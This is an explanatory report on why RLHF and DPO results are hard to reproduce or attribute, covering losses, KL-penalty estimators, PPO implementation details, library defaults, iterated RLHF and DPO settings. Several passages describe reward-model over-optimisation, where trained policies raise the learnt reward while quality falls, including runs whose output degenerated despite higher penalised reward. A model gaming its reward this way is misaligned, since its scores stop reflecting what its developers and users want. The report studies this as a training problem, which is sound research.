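# Differing practice and missing reporting standards in RLHF and direct preference optimisation

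## What do RLHF and DPO involve, and what does it mean to reproduce a result?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are methods for training a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers apply them after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. After pretraining alone, a model is more likely to continue a text than to answer a question. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the name George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through RLHF and related training, answered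 the same prompt in two sentences.

Comparisons are attractive training data because people can often judge between two answers more easily than they can write a very good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO. But groups that publish results under the name RLHF or DPO use different data, code, settings and evaluation, any of which may produce a gain that they credit to the method.

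### The RLHF pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a family of models built on GPT-3, set the pattern for language models that follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the models were trained. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts and 16 passes over the data.

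Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, with most of the answers sampled from the SFT models. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred, so a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it gives each answer a single score. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

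$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score for answer $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Training averages the loss over all pairs. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. When the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

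In the last stage the SFT model produced answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. The algorithm does not maximise the bare score. It works on a penalised reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

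Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives the same answer. The term in brackets is positive when training has made an answer more likely. Its average over the answers the model produces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, hence the name KL penalty.

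The weight β (beta) sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, so a smaller β lets the model change more to gain reward. Some penalty is necessary because the reward model has learnt only from answers like those in its training pairs, and its scores become unreliable on answers unlike them. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied, and that without it the model could end up producing only a few high-scoring ones.

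Even in its first account, OpenAI described two versions of the pipeline. One maximised only the penalised reward. The other added a term for continuing to predict pretraining text, to recover performance lost on standard language tasks. OpenAI uses the name InstructGPT for this second version unless it specifies otherwise.

### How DPO shortens it

DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised reward on average has an exact formula,

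$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each answer and raises or lowers it according to the reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible answer, so it is too expensive to compute in practice. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

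The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels. Putting the remainder into the reward-model loss, with the model under training in place of $\pi^*$, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

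The only new symbol, $s(x,y)$, is the bracketed term from the penalised reward, which measures how far training has raised an answer's probability above its probability under the reference policy. The loss compares this increase for the preferred and rejected answers. It contains no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as entering implicitly through the reference policy.

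An example with invented numbers shows how the loss is calculated. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −42, each summed over the answer's tokens. After some training, the model gives them −41 and −46. The gap between the two answers is 2 under the reference policy and 5 under the trained model, so training has widened it by 3. Multiplying 3 by β = 0.1 gives 0.3, the logistic function of 0.3 is 0.5744, and the loss is −log 0.5744, or 0.554. Before training, the model was identical to the reference policy, so the gap had not widened and the loss was 0.693.

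The loss fell even though the preferred answer became less likely, with its log-probability dropping from −40 to −41. DPO's loss falls when the margin between the preferred and rejected answers widens, and a model can widen it by making both answers less likely, provided the rejected one drops further. Lambert considers this one of the method's core issues and says its exact impact is not well known.

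The same four numbers with β = 0.5 give a loss of 0.201. For the preferred answer to count as 90% likely to win, the gap must widen by about 22 when β is 0.1, but by only 4.4 when β is 0.5. With a larger β, the training signal from a pair therefore weakens after a smaller move away from the reference policy, so β still restrains such moves, as it does in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

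The shared derivation gives DPO and RLHF the same optimum under the Bradley–Terry assumption, but a finite training run may stop well short of it, so the two methods can produce different models. They also learn from different data. RLHF with PPO is online, meaning that the model learns from answers it produces as it trains, while standard DPO is offline and uses a fixed dataset whose answers may have come from another model. The SFT model that produced those answers may be unavailable, in which case Rafailov and colleagues built a reference policy by first training on the preferred answers. Two groups running DPO on the same public dataset can therefore measure drift from different reference policies.

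Many DPO variants change the loss. ORPO, for instance, drops the reference policy, and SimPO averages the log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them.

### Preference training in the recipes of 2025 and 2026

Preference training is now one stage among several. In the current version of his book, dated September 2026, Lambert places it alongside SFT and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method bases the reward on checking the answer, such as whether a mathematical result is correct, so it needs no model of human preferences. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, released in November 2024, in these stages: SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, then a short run on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1, in 2025, relied mainly on checkable rewards and added preference reward models in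 the final stage, mixed with more reasoning problems. Later recipes, including those for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, train specialist models with SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, then merge their skills into a single model.

Lambert writes that recipes "still vary widely across models" and that the variance has grown as developers have gained more tools. A finished model's score in 2026 therefore reflects many stages, so it is a poor guide to what the preference stage contributed.

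### The parts of a recipe

In this report, a "recipe" is everything that determines a training result. A recipe for preference training has at least seven parts, the last of which is evaluation. Evaluation often relies on an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's.

| Part | What it includes | An example |
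|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The pretrained model, its SFT, and usually the reference policy | InstructGPT: GPT-3 after 16 passes over the SFT data |
| Preference pairs | Prompts, the source of the answers, number of pairs, filtering | Rafailov and colleagues, film reviews: four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, paired in all six ways |
| Annotators | The people or models that judge, their selection and instructions | InstructGPT: about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. Rafailov and colleagues, film reviews: an automatic sentiment classifier |
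| Loss | The formula that training minimises, with any added terms | InstructGPT: penalised reward plus a pretraining term |
| Code | The library or in-house program, its version, choices the formula leaves open | Rafailov and colleagues: their own PPO program, beside a run with the settings of the public TRL library |
| Settings | β, learning rate, batch size, length of training, stopping rule, seed | Rafailov and colleagues, DPO default: β 0.1, learning rate 0.000001, batches of 64 |
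| Evaluation | Test prompts, judge, wording of the judge's instructions, opponent | Rafailov and colleagues, summaries: GPT-4 as judge, with two wordings of the question |

Some of the parts depend on each other. Changing the starting model usually changes the reference policy in the DPO loss, and a stopping rule may depend on the evaluation.

### Three demands on a published result

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO, and that it matched or improved on the quality of PPO's answers in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. They tested models with up to 6 billion parameters. Reproducing that claim could mean three different things.

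In the narrowest sense, reproducing a result means running the same code on the same data and checking whether the numbers match. This requires the original files and the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data. Even then, different hardware and software can round the arithmetic differently, as Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*. If an LLM judged the outputs, an exact rerun also needs the same LLM. Rafailov and colleagues used a date-stamped version of GPT-4, which outsiders can use only while OpenAI offers it. A successful rerun also proves little about correctness, because the results may still be wrong due to errors or biases in the shared code, data or description (*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, 2024).

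A second team might instead write its own code from the paper alone. This tests whether the description is complete, and it can expose a bug that a rerun would repeat. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, cite Raff's attempt to reproduce the results of 255 machine-learning papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Pineau and colleagues caution that authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but the size of the gap still suggests that papers left out details their authors could supply. The count predates DPO and is not direct evidence about preference training, though Lambert recalls open groups struggling to reproduce even the basic techniques of closed laboratories.

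The most ambitious test is whether the same effect appears with another model or dataset. A finding that DPO does at least as well as PPO, for example, should hold on a larger model and on other kinds of prompt, even though the numbers will probably differ. A claim can pass the other two tests and fail this one, which matters most to anyone choosing a method for a new model. This test may also have had the least attention. Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers on scientific rigour in machine learning by main topic. Of these, 16.8% dealt with a new team using the original code and data, 4.0% with the original code on new data, and 15.8% with new code, new data or both.

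Researchers do not agree on what to call these tests. Work on language processing uses "a bewildering range of closely related terms", according to *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021). *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) gives the Association for Computing Machinery's definition, under which a result is replicable when a different team obtains it with a different experimental set-up. Pineau and colleagues use "replicable" only for the same analysis on different data, and "robust" for new code on the same data. A claim that a DPO result "replicates" may therefore mean that it was obtained with new code or on a new dataset.

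### The attribution problem

Even if two papers each pass all of these tests, the tests don't explain why one scores higher than the other. For example, one paper might report a win rate of 20% for a model trained with DPO, while another reports 26% for a model trained with a DPO variant. The second also uses a different starting model, different preference pairs, another learning rate and another judge. If the effects simply add up, the six-point difference is the sum of five unknown effects, which can't be worked out from their total alone. The new loss may account for all six points, or it may equally have lowered the win rate by three points while better pairs raised it by nine. Rerunning both papers exactly wouldn't distinguish these cases, because it would give 20% and 26% again in either one.

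This matters to anyone who wants to use the new loss with a different model, or who reads the paper as evidence that the loss is better, though hardly to a developer who wants to copy the second recipe whole. Pineau and colleagues describe the difficulty as general in machine learning, where papers compete for the top benchmark score and it is hard to tell whether the credited feature caused the gain. They point to studies in which new methods often proved no better than older ones once researchers had searched more thoroughly for good settings.

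Raff and colleagues recount a case from metric learning, a field that trains models to place similar items close together. Papers that proposed new methods also used different network layers and optimisers from the older systems they compared against. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim showed in 2020 that combining these changes had made the new methods' effects look larger than they were.

A controlled comparison addresses this by changing one part of the recipe and holding the rest fixed. If two papers' recipes differ in five parts and the effects simply add up, six training runs are enough: one with the first paper's recipe, and five that each swap in one part from the second. But parts can interact. If a loss helps one starting model and harms another, no single number describes its effect. Testing every combination of the five parts then takes 32 runs, not counting repeats with new seeds.

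Holding the rest fixed is also difficult, because the same setting can have different effects under different losses. DPO sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and SimPO averages them, so for a 50-token answer the SimPO value is one fiftieth as large. The same β would therefore weigh the preference signal very differently under the two losses, and a comparison with equal β would favour whichever loss that value suited. Tuning β separately for each loss is fairer, provided that both get the same number of tuning attempts.

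## Which implementation details vary in RLHF with a reward model?

RLHF with PPO has more implementation details to hold fixed than DPO, and many of them do not appear in any formula. For example, an implementation has to settle where to shorten long prompts, how to recognise the end of an answer, and which of the reward model's many outputs to use as the score. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) list 25 such details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They rebuilt from scratch the pipeline of a system for summarising Reddit posts that OpenAI described in 2020, two years before InstructGPT.

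### The reproduction and its failed runs

Huang and colleagues trained open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran SFT, reward-model training and PPO with four seeds at each size. They used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) of 0.000003 throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate separately for every stage.

Performance rose with model size, as OpenAI had found. The reward models, from smallest to largest, agreed with the human choice on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of validation pairs. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the best 6.9B model beat the human-written summary nearly 80% of the time, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, which may have helped them with the judge, but they also won more often than the SFT models among summaries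 of similar length. These results reproduce OpenAI's trend, but the exact numbers could not be expected to match because the code and starting models were different.

Two of the four 1B runs went wrong. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The models began to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Yet both runs achieved a higher penalised reward than the successful ones, so that number alone would be a misleading way to rank the runs.

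*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual course of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while quality as people judge it improves for a time and then often declines. The smallest reward models agreed with the judge, GPT-3.5, on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for the 2.8B models and 76.7% for the 6.9B models.

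### Where an answer ends and which number is its score

A model stops writing by producing an end-of-sequence token, which it learns to do from the end of each SFT answer. Programs process many answers at once and fill the shorter ones to a common length with a padding token, which the loss skips because it carries no information. Many programmers use the end-of-sequence token as the padding token, which Huang and colleagues advise against. The loss then skips the real end of each answer too, so the model never learns to stop and often keeps writing until it hits the length limit.

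This mistake also affects the reward. A reward model outputs a number at every token, but both OpenAI and Huang et al. used only the one at the end-of-sequence token. Training fits only that number to people's preferences, so the others have no clear meaning. In one example, a 1B reward model gave the first tokens of a summary −4.87, −4.47 and −5.85, and the end-of-sequence token 0.65. If an answer breaks off without an end-of-sequence token, the number at its last token is not a valid score.

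Huang and colleagues give these unfinished answers a fixed score of −1, which also discourages the model from writing past the limit. They call this the "EOS trick", where EOS stands for "end of sequence". Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for the company's TRL library, recommends a different method under the same name, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the answer's score. Suppose the reward model outputs 3 at the last token of an unfinished summary, while finished summaries average 1. Under the first rule, the unfinished summary scores −1, well below that average. Under the second, with a penalty of 1, it scores 2, which is still above the average.

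The fixed −1 can be a harsh penalty under one reward model and a bonus under another, depending on where each model's scores are centred. The reward-model loss doesn't determine this, because it depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. OpenAI shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and Huang and colleagues did the same.

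OpenAI's paper and code seem to differ on the reward model's initial weights. The reward model is built by replacing the SFT model's output layer with a "reward head", which computes a weighted sum of the model's $d$ internal values and begins with random weights. The paper gives the distribution of these weights as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, but Huang and colleagues found $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/\sqrt{d+1})$ in the code and treated the paper's version as a typo. For $d$ = 2,048, the second number is 0.00049 in the paper and 0.022 in the code, so if both are standard deviations, the code's initial weights are about 45 times as large. If the paper's number is instead a variance, as is common in this notation, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, which matches the code. A reader with only the paper can't tell which convention applies. Huang and colleagues followed the code and report no test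 of whether the choice affects the result.

### Probability ratios, dropout and rescaling in PPO

PPO works in rounds. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the model wrote 512 answers, and the program then passed over them four times, updating the model each time, before collecting new ones. For every token $y_t$ it computed the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

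Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the answer, before any updates on it, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $y_t$. PPO clips this ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once the probability of a good token has risen by 20%, raising it further does not improve the objective, which limits how far one batch of answers can move the model.

At the first update the two models are identical, so every ratio should be 1. Dropout, a common technique, switches off a random part of the network on each pass during training, so the same model gives the same token slightly different probabilities on two passes and the ratio moves away from 1. If the log-probability is −2.0 on the first pass and −1.7 on the second, the ratio is $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35, as if the model had already moved beyond the clipping limit. Clipping then cancels the token's update if the token should become more likely. Dropout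 also disturbs the KL penalty, which should be zero while the model still matches the reference policy. Huang and colleagues switched dropout off in all three stages.

PPO also needs a value model, which predicts the final reward from each point in an answer. The advantage, which is the difference between the reward an answer received and the value model's prediction, determines how strongly PPO encourages or discourages each token. Huang and colleagues initialised the value model from the trained reward model, as OpenAI did.

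Many programs then "whiten" the advantages, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Some also whiten the rewards, rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1, usually without shifting their mean. Huang and colleagues trained models with and without reward whitening. The models trained with it wrote shorter summaries that won less often, but among summaries of similar length the two sets of models performed about equally well. Two groups could therefore report different win rates for PPO because one whitened its rewards and got shorter answers. Reward whitening is the only PPO detail on the list for which Huang and colleagues report such a comparison. They justify most of the others by reasoning and by OpenAI's practice.

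### How programs estimate the KL penalty

Programs estimate the KL divergence from the tokens the model generates, because they cannot average over everything it might write. They use one of three common formulas, called k1, k2 and k3. Each depends on $r$, the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the model.

A toy example shows how they differ. Suppose a model can write only two tokens, A and B, and gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference policy gives A 0.25 and B 0.75. The true KL divergence is 0.144. The last two columns show the gradient, here the rate at which the penalty appears to grow as the model's probability of A rises. Its correct value is 1.099.

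| Estimate | Formula | Value at A | Value at B | Average | Gradient, penalty in the reward | Gradient, penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log r$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 | 1.099 | 0 |
| k2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.158 | 1.099 |
| k3 | $r - 1 - \log r$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.099 | 1.000 |

Both k1 and k3 give the right average. Programmers often prefer k3 because it generally varies less and is never negative. The code of AlpacaFarm, a set of tools for simulating RLHF, instead replaces k1's negative values with zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes that this lowers the variance but biases the estimate. In the toy case, it would raise k1's average to 0.347, more than twice the true value.

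Where an implementation puts the KL estimate matters as much as the formula for it. InstructGPT subtracted the estimate from the reward, where PPO treats it as a fixed number for each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using PPO's value model. It adds the KL estimate to the loss, where the program differentiates it.

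Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed why differentiating the estimate usually gives the wrong gradient. Changing the model affects its average penalty by changing both the estimate at each token and which tokens the model produces. A penalty in the loss captures only the change in the estimate, and a penalty in the reward captures only the change in tokens. With k1, the effect of the change in the estimate averages out to zero, so putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss imposes no penalty and only adds noise.

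With k3 in the loss, training penalises the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which leads to a different optimum. The exponential $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ disappears from the formula for the best policy, which becomes

$$\pi^*_{\text{swapped}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda - r(x,y)}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Take two answers that the reference policy considers equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0, and set β to 0.1. The intended optimum gives the better answer a probability of 99.995%, and the swapped one 95.2%. Two papers can thus print the same equation and the same β and still train towards different models.

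Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct, the Allen Institute's training code, among the projects that these errors may affect. They add that a loss computed token by token misses each token's effect on later ones. So even k2, which gives the correct gradient for a single token, gives only part of the gradient for a whole answer.

### What the choice of estimate does to training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1.

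With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. With k3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every value. Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and high variance caused the collapse. The bias can do harm by penalising tokens that are already less likely under the model than under the reference policy. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the reference policy gives it 0.5, k1 is −1.61, and subtracting it raises the reward for that token. But k3 is 2.39, so subtracting it lowers the reward and makes the token even less likely.

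The other two arrangements trained stably, and k1 in the reward produced better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were higher by a relative average of 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.9%) than on the science subjects (3.7%). Readers could easily mistake gains of this size for the effect of a new algorithm.

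In these experiments, smaller values of β generally worked better, and in a further experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run without any KL penalty did best. The same ranking may not hold for RLHF with a learned reward model, because the penalty must then also limit over-optimisation, whereas these experiments used checkable answers.

The stability of k3 in the loss may not carry over to other kinds of model either. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability when k3 is in the loss of diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. That paper's remedy is to use k2 in the loss, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that k2's gradient is correct only for answers that the current model has just written. The gradient becomes biased when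 a program reuses answers after an update, as PPO does. The 2026 paper also describes a hybrid, k3+, that reports the value of k3 but trains with the gradient of k2, so a published KL curve would look the same whether it was labelled k3 or k3+.

### What libraries choose by default

Teams that use a public library inherit many of these choices from it. In the documentation for verl, a widely used library, *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* describes placing the KL penalty in either the reward or the loss. Switching on the loss version removes the penalty from the reward. The loss version is off by default, but verl's *Config Explanation* still gives it a weight and a KL estimator, "low_var_kl", which is k3. For an older version of TRL, Hugging Face's *Trainer* lists a KL weight that starts at 0.2 and changes during training to keep the divergence near a target.

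| Recipe | Learning rate | KL weight | Position of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.000003 | 0.05 | Reward |
| TRL, older defaults | 0.00001 | 0.2 at the start, then adjusted | Reward |
| verl defaults | 0.000001 | 0.001 | Loss, if the user switches it on |

The KL weights differ by a factor of up to 200, but comparing them means little because they can apply to different quantities, such as k3 in the loss (with a weight of 0.001) or k1 in the reward (0.05). The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the rewards.

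An example command in Hugging Face's newer TRL documentation makes one pass over each batch of answers, whereas Huang and colleagues made four. For the Trinity-RFT library, ModelScope's *Configuration Guide* shows an example with no KL penalty in the reward and the k2 KL estimator in the loss. If users leave these fields blank, the library fills them in according to the selected algorithm, so the users' settings file may not record the choice.

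Defaults also change over time. One version of verl's *Config Explanation* sets the entropy coefficient, the weight of a bonus for varied output, to 0.001. In a later version, verl sets it to zero. "We used verl with default settings" therefore describes at least two configurations unless the paper gives the version.

### Repeating the cycle: iterated RLHF

The choices so far arise within a single round of RLHF, but many developers run several. Between rounds, they collect new preferences on the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model, hoping to correct it where the policy has learnt to exploit it. They then run PPO again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied three further choices this creates: which preference data to reuse, how to combine old and new reward models, and where to start the policy in each round.

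In the experiments, a 7B "gold" reward model simulated the human annotators, and its scores served as the true measure of quality. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained against reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. Each of the four rounds collected preferences on 1,000 instructions. Most configurations ran with eight seeds.

After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed above zero even at high divergence in runs that restarted from the SFT model. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and every design still showed some over-optimisation.

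Pooling the preference data from all rounds gave higher scores than using only the latest data or a constant-size sample from all rounds, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the others. At equal size, the sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest data alone, which suggests that the advantage came mostly from the amount of data rather than its age.

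With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the parameters of successive reward models brought no clear improvement over using the newest one. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score from any of them came close to the results from pooled data. A team that tested only the smaller size would have found no clear benefit from combining reward models.

The starting policy mattered a great deal, and restarting from the SFT model each round was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds did not recover.

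The models were small and the simulated annotators came from a single reward model, so the size of these effects may not carry over to human feedback on larger models. Still, the description "four rounds of RLHF" can apply both to a run that kept improving and to one that got worse in the second round and never recovered.

### Do such details belong in a paper?

Some evidence supports the view that a paper should explain the idea and leave implementation details to the code. Padding prompts on the left instead of the right changed the average score of Huang and colleagues' 6.9B reward model by about 0.0005, which they consider negligible. They also suspect that any special token would work as an end marker, as long as the model always receives one. A paper that gave such details the same prominence as the KL penalty would be harder to use.

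Code does not always supply the missing details, though. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's paper, data, a released model and some of OpenAI's code, but they still had to infer parts of the method. OpenAI had trained on a million answers, but the dataset held only 116,722 prompts, so they made "an educated guess" that OpenAI had gone through the prompts between eight and nine times. They could also only suspect that unfinished summaries had received a score of −1. Complete code shows what a program did but not which lines the result depends on, and a reader has no reason to check a line that the paper's equation appears to describe.

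The objection is weakest for details that change what training optimises. With k3 in the loss, training moves towards a different optimum from the one the usual RLHF equation describes, and the treatment of unfinished answers determines which of them training reinforces. A paper can state these choices in one sentence, such as "k1 in the reward, β = 0.05, a score of −1 for unfinished answers, no reward whitening." The padding side and the library version can go in a configuration file released with the paper.

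## How much does a DPO result depend on its settings?

DPO avoids the implementation details of PPO, but developers still have to choose β, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data (epochs) and the form of the loss.

### Settings in published recipes

Several later models used settings from Zephyr, a chat model that Hugging Face built from Mistral 7B. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and three epochs. Their preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

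The Allen Institute for AI reused these settings for Tülu 2, according to *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023). *OLMo* (2024) uses the same values and credits Tülu 2 for them. *OPTune* (2024) uses the same learning rate, but with batches of 128, a different optimiser (RMSProp) and pairs that the model generates during training.

The β values look very different in work on "delta learning", the idea that a pair is useful when one answer is clearly better than the other, even if neither is very good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a search over values of 5 and 10, and *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same two. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies the idea to a large open model, pairing answers that no longer help in SFT with even worse ones.

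| Recipe | β | Learning rate, in millionths | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, default | 0.1 | 1 | Batches of 64 |
| Tunstall and colleagues (Zephyr) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 epochs, batches of 32, UltraFeedback pairs; log-probabilities summed, no SFT term in the loss |
| Ivison and colleagues (Tülu 2) | 0.1, from Zephyr | 0.5 | 3 epochs, UltraFeedback pairs |
| *OLMo* | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 epochs |
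| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, analysis runs | 5 or 10 | 0.05, 0.07 or 0.1 | Pairs for 100,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 data |
| *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* | 5 or 10 | Range adjusted to the dataset | TRL library, pairs from several small models |

The SFT term in the table is an optional addition to the loss. DPO tends to lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, and the SFT term counters this by keeping the preferred answer likely.

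Tülu 2 offers some support for copying settings. Ivison and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and were surprised that Zephyr's DPO settings worked at every size. They used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. DPO raised the win rate by 11.2 points at 7B, 10.6 at 13B and 8.5 at 70B. But the 70B model's average over seven benchmarks fell by 1.7 points, mainly because its multilingual question-answering score fell by 17.8. Ivison and colleagues suspect that their mostly English data caused that drop. The experiment shows that Zephyr's settings can work at 70B, but other settings may work better.

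The number of epochs alone can change the conclusion. Zephyr's SFT model had a win rate of 85.7% on AlpacaEval. After one epoch of DPO the win rate was 86.1%, a difference smaller than the standard error, but the final model, trained for three epochs, reached 90.6%. A team that stopped after one epoch could have reported that DPO had almost no effect on the AlpacaEval win rate. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the score rose from 6.64 to 7.00 after one epoch and 7.34 after three.

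That team would have had a reason to stop after one epoch, because by then the model already ranked nearly all its training pairs correctly, a common sign of overfitting. Tunstall and colleagues also found that longer DPO training made the results worse if they had trained the SFT model for more than one epoch. The best length of DPO training therefore depended on how long the SFT model had been trained.

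### Why equal β does not mean equal training

Some recipes divide each answer's summed log-probability by its number of tokens, as SimPO does. This is called length normalisation, and it changes the effect of β.

Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each have 200 tokens, and training has widened the gap between their log-probabilities by 20 relative to the reference policy. If the loss uses log-probabilities summed over tokens and β is 0.1, the margin inside the logistic function is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The loss is then 0.127, and the preferred answer has an implied 88% chance of winning. If the loss uses per-token averages with the same β, the gap is 20/200 = 0.1, the margin is 0.01, and the loss is 0.688, only slightly below its value of 0.693 before training.

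Each pair's gradient is scaled by one minus the logistic function of its margin. This factor is 0.12 with sums and 0.50 with averages, so the pair has little further effect under the summed loss but still changes the model almost as strongly as at the start of training under the averaged loss. At the same β, the averaged loss therefore does much less to keep the model near its reference policy.

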